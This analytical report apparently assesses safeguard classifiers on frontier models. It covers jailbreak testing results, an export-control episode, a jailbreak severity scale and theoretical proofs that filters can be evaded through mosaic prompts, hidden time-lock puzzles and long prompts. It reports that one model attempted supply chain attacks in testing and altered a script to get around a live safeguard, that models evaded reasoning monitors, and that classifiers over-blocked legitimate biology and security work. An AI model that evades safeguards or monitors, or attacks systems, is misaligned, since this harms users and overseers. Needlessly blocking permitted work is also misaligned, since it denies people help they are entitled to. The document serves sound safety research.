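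| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack to the launch version | One working Firefox exploit, and jailbreaks on several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Anthropic highlighted in its launch announcement that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in "over 1,000 hours of testing", but testers spent nearly all of that time on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The two systems used the same classifier but different probes, because a probe depends on the underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges this difference in the system card.

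The private bounty adds very little evidence. Participants in the public bounty succeeded about twice in 100,000 attempts. At that rate, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average, so we would expect none even if Fable 5 were as easy to break as the modified Opus 4.8. Unlike real attackers, participants also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block or use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

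The UK institute's result is more informative because its testers are highly skilled and attacked the safeguards that Anthropic was about to release. They needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. The safeguards did better on long tasks, where the testers sometimes got several harmful steps but couldn't reliably get a whole attack. Long tasks matter more for serious hacking, so this is a meaningful success for Anthropic. But the institute described its results as interim and was still improving the attack when Fable 5 came out.

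### The first jailbreak claims

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, because some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

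Anthropic's main argument was that the classifiers are separate from the model, so persuading the model not to refuse doesn't disable them. This is correct, and if Opus 4.8 wrote some of the answers, the fallback probably worked as intended. However, Anthropic's list of fallback classifiers doesn't include psychological manipulation, so the argument hardly applies to answers on that topic. SecurityWeek reports no outside check of the answers, which leaves only the conflicting accounts of Anthropic and the jailbreaker.

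0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from researchers, found that 11 techniques in its catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. 0DIN calls 11 a minimum because it lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. The count doesn't measure how harmful the answers were, and the test was static because it used only existing techniques. Still, the drop is large and is consistent with FAR.AI's later failure to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 without adaptive attacks.

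### Amazon's finding and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

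The order covered Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had lifted that model's cyber safeguards, which suggests the government was worried about the underlying model's abilities as well as the bypass. When two products share the same weights, a failure in one product's overlay can raise doubts about both.

Anthropic objected immediately. It called the technique narrow and said it had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026), a summary of the company's statement. Anthropic argued that the government would essentially stop all new model releases if it applied the same standard to everyone.

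Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the evidence for this position. In the company's tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, an attacker would have gained nothing from using Fable 5 on these examples. The tests don't show what the technique could have achieved on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, but it doesn't describe how it tested this.

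Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so, like other static tests, it doesn't show how well the classifier would block attacks adapted to evade it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. But Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't say how long the testers spent or what they tried, so CAISI's verdict carries less weight than the UK institute's more specific and less flattering findings.

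The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached only the "safety margin", a band of requests that Fable 5 blocks even though they are probably harmless.

A developer would want this because a jailbreak can lower the score a classifier gives a harmful request. Suppose a jailbreak disguises a request well enough to lower its score from 0.7 to 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would let the disguised request through. A threshold of 0.4 would block it, but would also block a harmless question about firewalls that scores 0.45. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin, which protects against jailbreaks that lower the score a little, but not against one that lowers it to 0.1.

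After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
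| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The second row includes much of the daily work of security professionals. When the classifier blocks a consultant whose client has asked for a penetration test, Anthropic counts the block as correct because the classifier can't tell who is asking or whether they have permission. The consultant would call it a false positive, so the false-positive rate depends on whose definition we use.

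### What the margin cost users

At launch, Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, pointed out that this isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes the blocks Anthropic intended. It is only an upper bound on the share of sessions with false positives. The actual share may not be far below that bound, since attacks probably make up a very small share of real traffic.

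Security defenders had the strongest complaint. The programmer Willison (2026) endorsed an argument by the security researcher Katie Moussouris that the export controls harmed US cyber defence. The Amazon researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Moussouris described the results as scripts for testing patches. Willison added that coding models are supposed to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important ones to fix.

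This criticism was aimed at the government, but it also applies to Anthropic's response. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Defenders therefore lost some of the model's help so that the classifier could block something attackers could get from many other models, according to Anthropic's own evidence.

Some of this caution is defensible. Attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it, so helping defenders can also help attackers. Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit generation, but it is a weaker reason for blocking debugging.

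Biologists were affected more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The block also affected people asking about their lab results. Anthropic chose it because good and bad uses of biology can be very hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone doing the same work today would ask questions that look a lot like those of someone planning to poison a person.

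In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so the change helped patients, students and doctors more than drug developers.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for this. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. The size of the drop does show how broad the original filter was. Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. This seems right for most users, since people who never ask about biology got the model sooner and lost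 nothing.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard for requests for help with developing frontier language models. The blogger Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had announced in the original system card that it would make the model less effective at this work without telling the user, through methods such as changing the user's prompt and applying steering vectors. After a strong public backlash, Anthropic replaced this safeguard within 48 hours with the same visible fallback that it used for other subjects.

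This is a rare case of a company saying it planned to use steering as a safeguard in a commercial model. The problem was mostly the secrecy. Users who see a notice that Opus 4.8 has answered know which model they got, but if steering quietly makes Fable 5 worse, they can't tell whether the task was too hard, the model made a mistake or a classifier misjudged the request. An outside researcher could publish a poor result for Fable 5 without realising that it reflected the safeguard. Hidden steering also makes false alarms nearly impossible to report, and the side effects found in studies of steering suggest that there would have been some.

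### A scale for jailbreak severity

The government, Amazon and Anthropic had disagreed less about what happened than about how much it mattered. Anthropic responded by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

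- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into an attack once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, scores zero.

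The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the other three scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw that month, and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that lets a model find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero.

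### Does the scale answer the critics?

The Amazon finding would also get CJS-0, the lowest rating on the scale, because Anthropic's evidence indicates that other models could do everything in the report. Yet this jailbreak led to Fable 5 going offline for 19 days. The low rating may be a sensible correction, or Anthropic may have defined the scale so that the failure doesn't count.

One argument for the scale is that a bypass matters to the public mainly because of the harm it makes possible. If an attacker could get the same help from a small, cheap model, shutting down Fable 5 prevents almost nothing and takes a useful tool away from defenders. Part of the idea also predates the event. In its launch-day system card, Anthropic distinguished universal jailbreaks from those that work on one task, and treated the latter as less worrying.

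The scale can lead assessors to confuse what a tester demonstrated with what the technique can do. Responsible testers tend to use known or planted flaws, as the Amazon researchers did, because looking for new ones in software that people rely on could be dangerous. Other tools can often find those flaws too, in which case the capability gain is zero and the assessment ends before the assessor has to consider how broadly the technique works. Assessors could raise the level at their discretion, but a better rule would be to try the technique on harder targets before scoring the gain as zero.

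The severity level also depends on what other companies do. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, every jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe, even though Fable 5's classifiers have not improved. The lower level correctly reflects how much extra harm a jailbreak could do at that time, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the classifiers work. If every company grades its failures against the others' weakest products, none of them has much reason to improve.

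Finally, the draft leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment, and so far the main assessor has been Anthropic. It chose which models to compare with Fable 5 in the Amazon case and decided that the answers Pliny the Liberator posted were harmless. It may well have been right both times, but someone else should do the scoring if governments are supposed to rely on the scale.

The scale is a good way to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, and it is a fair response to those who treated any bypass as an emergency. It doesn't resolve doubts about whether the overlay can do its job, because the doubters still count a request that the classifier wrongly let through as a failure, even if it turned out to be harmless.

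### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic soon began to use the scale in its own claims. In June, it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 made a weaker claim, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" in either model. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak known to only one expert team might not qualify, so the September claim could be true even if someone had found a universal jailbreak over the summer.

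Anthropic also published more direct evidence. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which was permitted behaviour. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of these led to a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well alone, but doesn't report testing this. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions and produced no working exploits in 24 further scenarios.

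These results are good, especially because the underlying model had become more dangerous. Without safeguards, it turned Firefox crashes into working exploits in 98% of attempts, up from 88.4%. In Anthropic's own automated tests, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5.

The rules had also changed. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code and blocks such searches only in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks attackers benefit more. In some of Gray Swan's scenarios, it also wrote inputs that demonstrate a flaw, as the current policy permits. Fable 5.1 therefore seems to allow much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, which Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop. This helps the defenders who complained, but it also means that the lower rate of false alarms reflects looser rules as well as better classifiers. Anthropic reports that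 Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Opus 5.

Choosing a fallback model has become harder. Fable 5.1 sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 even though the newer Opus 5 was available, probably because Opus 5 produced working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts without safeguards, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If a developer always falls back to its second-best model, the fallback will keep getting more dangerous. Staying with an older model avoids this but makes each false alarm worse for the user.

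In October, Anthropic reported that having Claude assess its own conversations had uncovered large-scale misuse since June that the company's other methods hadn't identified. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it has answered. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures rely on the stronger classifier's labels, harm that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

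This weakens Anthropic's reply to Pliny the Liberator, because a review that finds no evidence of misuse is only as reliable as its tools, and the company later found gaps in those tools. It doesn't prove that anyone broke the classifiers, since the misuse may have involved subjects that they don't cover.

Anthropic's next release in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, was again one model with two sets of safeguards, which differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In one biology exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to do work that graders estimated would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that tests of this kind will give warning before a model crosses it.

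## Are there limits that no overlay can overcome?

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifiers more than once in the model's first few months. Three theoretical papers argue, each for a different reason, that an overlay would not become unbreakable even if its developer fixed every weakness testers found. How well these arguments apply to real overlays depends mostly on their assumptions.

### Can a filter judge harm from text?

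We can't always tell from a program's code what it will do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) connects this problem to Rice's theorem, a 1953 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. A filter that must block every malicious program and allow every other one would have to decide whether each program is malicious, so it will sometimes be wrong.

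Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. The theorem rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't verify would never let a malicious one through, but it would also block a lot of useful code. Antivirus software has the same limitation, and people still find it worth using.

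Their next argument also works for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and the developer forbids D. If a user has a private code in which A stands for D, then A gives this user the forbidden content, and the filter should block it. But B or C could stand for D in some other code, and the filter has no way to detect which code the user is using. It must therefore either block all four answers or risk letting forbidden content through.

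This proof depends heavily on how Glukhov and colleagues define a correct filter. They require it to treat a coded text as harmful whenever the recipient can decode it, and by that standard almost any sentence could count as harmful for some recipient. The model also has to apply the code accurately. Models in 2023 often made mistakes on such tasks, but models that can run programs come much closer to meeting this condition.

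The proof by Glukhov and colleagues covers filters that see only the answer. They say it doesn't apply to a filter that also sees the request, and they didn't study methods that read a model's activations. The proof therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's exchange classifier or its probe.

Their third argument is harder to avoid. Suppose a school's chatbot must not write students' essays. A student could ask for an outline in one conversation and for a paragraph on each point in several others, then put the pieces together. No single answer breaks the rule. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt, and it can defeat any filter that judges each conversation separately.

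Even if a filter allows only two different answers, each answer can carry one bit of information, so enough answers can carry any text. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 24,000 answers, which a provider would have a good chance of noticing.

Of the three arguments, this one has the most support from tests. In ten of the possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported in Fable 5.1's safeguards, the testers split a forbidden task into permitted requests. But Glukhov and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to know what the parts are and how they fit together, which a novice often won't. The need for this knowledge is only a partial protection, because the model might supply some of it.

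They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where perfect detection is rarely possible, and use tools such as user monitoring and access control. With access control, a developer decides which users and data sources to trust and limits what untrusted text can trigger. A stricter option allows only requests and answers the developer has approved in advance, but this would turn the model into little more than a lookup table.

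### A small chance that grows with the prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the underlying model instead of a filter. They describe the model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to each text. It combines a component that behaves badly, P₋, with one that behaves well, P₊, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Safety training can make α very small. But a language model adapts to the text it receives, so every sentence of the prompt changes the weights. A sentence that is three times as likely to come from P₋ as from P₊ triples the odds of P₋.

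Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If each such sentence triples the odds, five of them raise the odds to 243 to 99, which is a weight of about 71%.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight if it starts at 1% | Weight if it starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 86% |

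Making the bad component 100 times rarer delays the change by only about four sentences, because 3⁴ is 81. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some prompt of the following length is always enough:

Length in sentences = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β is a lower limit on the average amount each sentence adds to the logarithm of the odds. In the example it is log 3, or about 1.1. Behaviour scores run from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and ε is how close the model's score must come to the bad component's. With α at 1% and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 7.5, so eight sentences would be enough.

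A protective system prompt lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also add weight to P₊ because they count as well-behaved text, so the user has to write more. This fits Owiredu-Ashley's small study, in which models tended to refuse more firmly in later rounds.

The theorem also covers best-of-n sampling, in which software generates n answers and keeps the one that scores safest. Best-of-n sampling adds (log n)/β sentences to the required prompt. In the example, generating 100 answers takes 100 times as much computation, but the attacker needs only about four more sentences. The result holds even if the scoring is perfect, because the method has to return one of the answers even when all 100 are bad. The theorem does not cover a classifier that can block all of them.

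Wolf and colleagues tested their prediction on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, using prompts that expressed the undesirable side of a personality trait. The model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, and a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated α at below one in 60 million for Llama models, but each sentence multiplied the odds by roughly 150 or more. β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version before safety training, so safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger. They leave this as a conjecture, based on only two traits.

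The theory assumes that the bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that it differs clearly from the good one. These assumptions are plausible for opinions and personality, which the experiments measured. They are less clearly true for dangerous technical help, because a prompt that gets a model to answer does not necessarily make the answer correct.

Wolf and colleagues use their theorem to argue for methods that control a model while it runs, so it supports overlays more than it counts against them. They don't analyse separate filters or steering. A fixed steering vector probably wouldn't avoid the problem, because the steered model still assigns a probability to each text, and the same arithmetic applies if a bad component keeps some of the weight.

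### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that are separate from the model. Its main result is about prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Most developers want such a filter, because one that needs as much computation as the model would double the computation for every request.

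The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little time to create but a long time to solve. The best-known version asks for this number:

r^(2^t) mod n

To solve a time-lock puzzle, you start with a number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help.

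For example, suppose r = 2, n = 33 and t = 1,000,000. Someone who doesn't know the factors of n has to square a million times. The puzzle's creator knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can replace the exponent, 2ᵗ, with its remainder after dividing by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 16, so the creator only has to calculate 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Anyone could factor 33, but real puzzles use primes so large that there is no known practical way to recover them from n.

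Ball and colleagues construct a model that can find and solve a puzzle hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. The solution reveals a harmful request, which the model then carries out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it has to allow both or block both.

They prove several related results. In the table, an efficient filter is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

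| Filter checks | Which filters fail | What the proof needs | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | A model that solves hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | All efficient ones | A secret key shared by model and attacker | One-way functions |
| Prompts | All efficient ones | A model with its own public key | Public-key encryption |
| Answers | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Harm that depends on a hidden puzzle | Time-lock puzzles |

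They also show that rewriting suspicious prompts instead of blocking them doesn't solve the problem if some hidden watermarks can survive the same kind of rewriting.

These theorems prove that such filters can't protect some models, but they don't prove this for any model that people use. Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived, but note that seemingly artificial weaknesses have caused real damage. In 2016, an attacker used one to steal over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The comparison is limited because the flaw in that contract already existed, whereas someone would have to train a model to decode hidden requests, or the model would have to develop that behavior by itself.

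There is a little evidence on whether current models could do something similar. OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly when testers told them to. But it saw no sign that they hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, which is closer to what the proofs require.

The result about answers also requires harm that is hard to judge from the text. If the constructed model solved a puzzle and then wrote plain instructions for a weapon, an output classifier could still recognise them. Ball and colleagues therefore consider cases such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Their theorem is more worrying for long-term plans than for weapons instructions, which an expert can usually recognise.

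### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

In October 2026, AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many claims about how hard problems are. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. It held that solving the hardest cases takes time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI's model also found one.

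This doesn't undermine the theorems of Ball and colleagues, which don't assume the hypothesis. They require problems that no efficient algorithm can solve, and an algorithm can beat exponential time without being efficient. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, steps. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP, which would rule out one-way functions.

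The new algorithms have no practical use either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a new way for a quantum computer to attack two encryption standards based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and doesn't help conventional computers. Rumours that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, were false. This matters because the puzzle in the example relies on the same kind of number. Ball and colleagues also cite newer puzzles based on lattices, and a panel of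 cryptographers found that Anthropic's attack gives no improvement against the simpler, less structured kind.

Two days later, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the warnings to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can't check whether those findings affect time-lock puzzles.

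Nobody has publicly broken the cryptographic assumptions, but they are less secure than they seemed in 2025. They were never certain, since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (Quanta Magazine, 2022), and AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes the security of public-key encryption as an open mathematical question.

If the assumptions failed, one of the results would still hold in a limited form. A model and an attacker who share a secret key as long as the message can hide a single request from any prompt filter, however powerful, without assuming that any problem is hard. The absence of one-way functions would also have consequences beyond prompt filters, since most secure cryptography would be impossible without them.

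### What the theorems leave open

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show how much effort it takes to find. In FAR.AI's tests, that effort differed enormously between models with similar kinds of safeguards. The theorems also apply equally to a filter that stops almost nobody and one that stops nearly everyone except a skilled team. That difference may matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The guarantees from control theory described earlier don't get around these limits, because they depend on an exact test for harm.

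Developers could also use a stronger filter. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues applies only to prompt filters much weaker than the model, so it doesn't cover a filter that can solve the same puzzles as the model. They object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe. This objection is fair if the filter and the model are equally useful, but a model that is good at judging requests may be poor at answering them, and a system that outputs only yes or no is probably easier to check. The theorems that assume a key also apply to stronger filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker.

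Probes might provide some of this strength with little compute. If a model has to decode a hidden request before it can act on it, the decoded request should leave some trace in the activations. A probe can read those activations without decoding the request again. Ball and colleagues studied filters that have no access to the model's internals, so their theorems don't rule this out. However, a model could represent the request in a way that the probe hasn't learned to detect.

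Account-level monitoring is the most natural answer to the mosaic argument, because it can combine evidence from separate conversations. The arithmetic that helped the attacker in Wolf and colleagues' mixture can help the provider here. Suppose one user in 10,000 is working on a forbidden task, and such a user is three times as likely as anyone else to send each request seen on an account. One request raises the probability that the account belongs to such a user to only 0.03%, far too low to justify a block. Ten requests raise it to 86%, if each is independent evidence.

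An attacker can respond by spreading the ten requests over ten accounts, which leaves each account at 0.03%. The provider then has to link the accounts, for instance through payment details. An attacker who uses a second company's model for some parts is harder to counter, because neither company sees the whole task.

### Removing the overlay

The attackers discussed so far had to get past the overlay, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that users of a model with public weights can change or bypass any part of the system around it.

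Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove than overlays, but later fine-tuning can erode them even when nobody intends it. This happened when Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Qwen 2.5 32B to report steering vectors. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards can choose training data that does so much more directly.

The safety gap is the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them. The gap was large in Anthropic's hacking tests of Fable 5 and in Fonseca and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with its "uncensored" version. If a company improves its model's abilities and its overlay at the same time, the product may look as safe as before while the gap grows.

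For models with public weights, Siddiqui and colleagues think the best defence is to control the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Some recent work has used this method to make models more robust, even against people with full access to the weights. But the developer has to find nearly all the relevant text in an enormous dataset, and retrain the model if too much gets through. A model might also infer the missing knowledge from harmless facts, or get it from a prompt. Filtering also removes some useful material, since vaccine research needs much of the same virology as weapons research.

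Removing knowledge after training seems less reliable. Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which models kept traces of what they had supposedly unlearned, and the knowledge later came back. They add that current benchmarks often can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. A low benchmark score after unlearning is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe to publish.

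### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers

Once the overlay is off, the model itself can also be a source of risk, not just its users. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. Socket, a software security company, reports in its article *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model attempted supply chain attacks on simulated maintainers. In a supply chain attack, the attacker slips harmful code into software that other programs depend on.

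This is direct evidence that the underlying model will attempt attacks that the classifiers are meant to prevent. It doesn't show how often the product would attempt them, because ordinary users get Astra with more safeguards. It also doesn't show whether the classifiers would have stopped these attempts; testers would have to repeat the same tasks with the classifiers on to find out. But the test conditions aren't purely artificial, because developers' own staff and vetted partners sometimes use models with fewer safeguards.

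Other results are more favourable to Astra. OpenAI reports that it is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a separate simulation described by Socket, Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. However, in one of these cases Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system, and it received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials.

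The underlying model therefore seems improved in most respects but still not safe enough to trust without an overlay. A rate of one in 1,600 is low for a single user, but if the simulation resembled real use, a million tasks would produce hundreds of serious incidents.

### Is controlling capabilities a separate goal?

A defender of overlays can reply that overlays were never meant to change the model. In their February 2026 position paper, Siddiqui and colleagues argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment. Alignment means getting a model to follow human intentions and values, which depend heavily on context. The same explanation might be fine in a classroom and illegal somewhere else, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context. For example, it would forbid detailed help with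 making a human pathogen more lethal, no matter who asked or why.

On this view, a classifier can be adequate even if the model behind it still has the dangerous ability, as long as nobody can get the model to use it. Siddiqui and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly aligned model would need such limits, as a backstop in case alignment fails. They think making dangerous knowledge harder to obtain is worthwhile even if removing it is hopeless, as some believe, because most attackers have limited resources.

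The reply is convincing when the danger is misuse by people who can reach the model only through the company's service. An overlay can prevent a lot of that harm without changing the model's values, even when the user has a persuasive story. An overlay works much less well when the weights leak.

It also doesn't settle what the model might do on its own. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate problems. Classifiers that look for dangerous requests may not help much when the request is ordinary and the model chooses a harmful way to carry it out. Limits on the model's tools could be more useful. Siddiqui and colleagues describe systems that label each piece of information by how trustworthy it is and refuse sensitive actions, such as bank transfers, that depend on untrusted text. This rule can give a firm guarantee only if the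 labels are right. Tracking how each piece of text influences an answer can also take more computation than writing the answer.

Fixed limits suit some subjects better than others. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot how to make a pathogen more lethal, but security consultants need to break into their clients' systems. If a company bans such help in every context, it loses many legitimate uses, as Fable 5's users found. If it makes exceptions for people with permission, context matters again and attackers can pretend to have permission. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that controlling capabilities, rather than alignment itself, causes most of the loss of usefulness in current models. The complaints about Fable 5's biology filter are consistent with this.

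Current overlays also don't meet their definition, which requires that nobody can draw out the forbidden ability, even by deliberate attack. By December 2025, the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Treating capability control as a separate goal is a good reason to judge overlays by what they prevent, but it doesn't make them strong enough to meet that goal. Better alignment would still help when an overlay fails, because the classifier can't miss an attack that the model doesn't attempt.

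## What evidence would settle the doubts?

If we judge overlays by what they prevent, we have to decide before testing which results would count as a failure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to do this. Each company picks its own tests and pass marks, so outsiders can't easily tell whether "no universal jailbreak" at one company is better than "94.8% caught" at another.

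### What would count for and against an overlay

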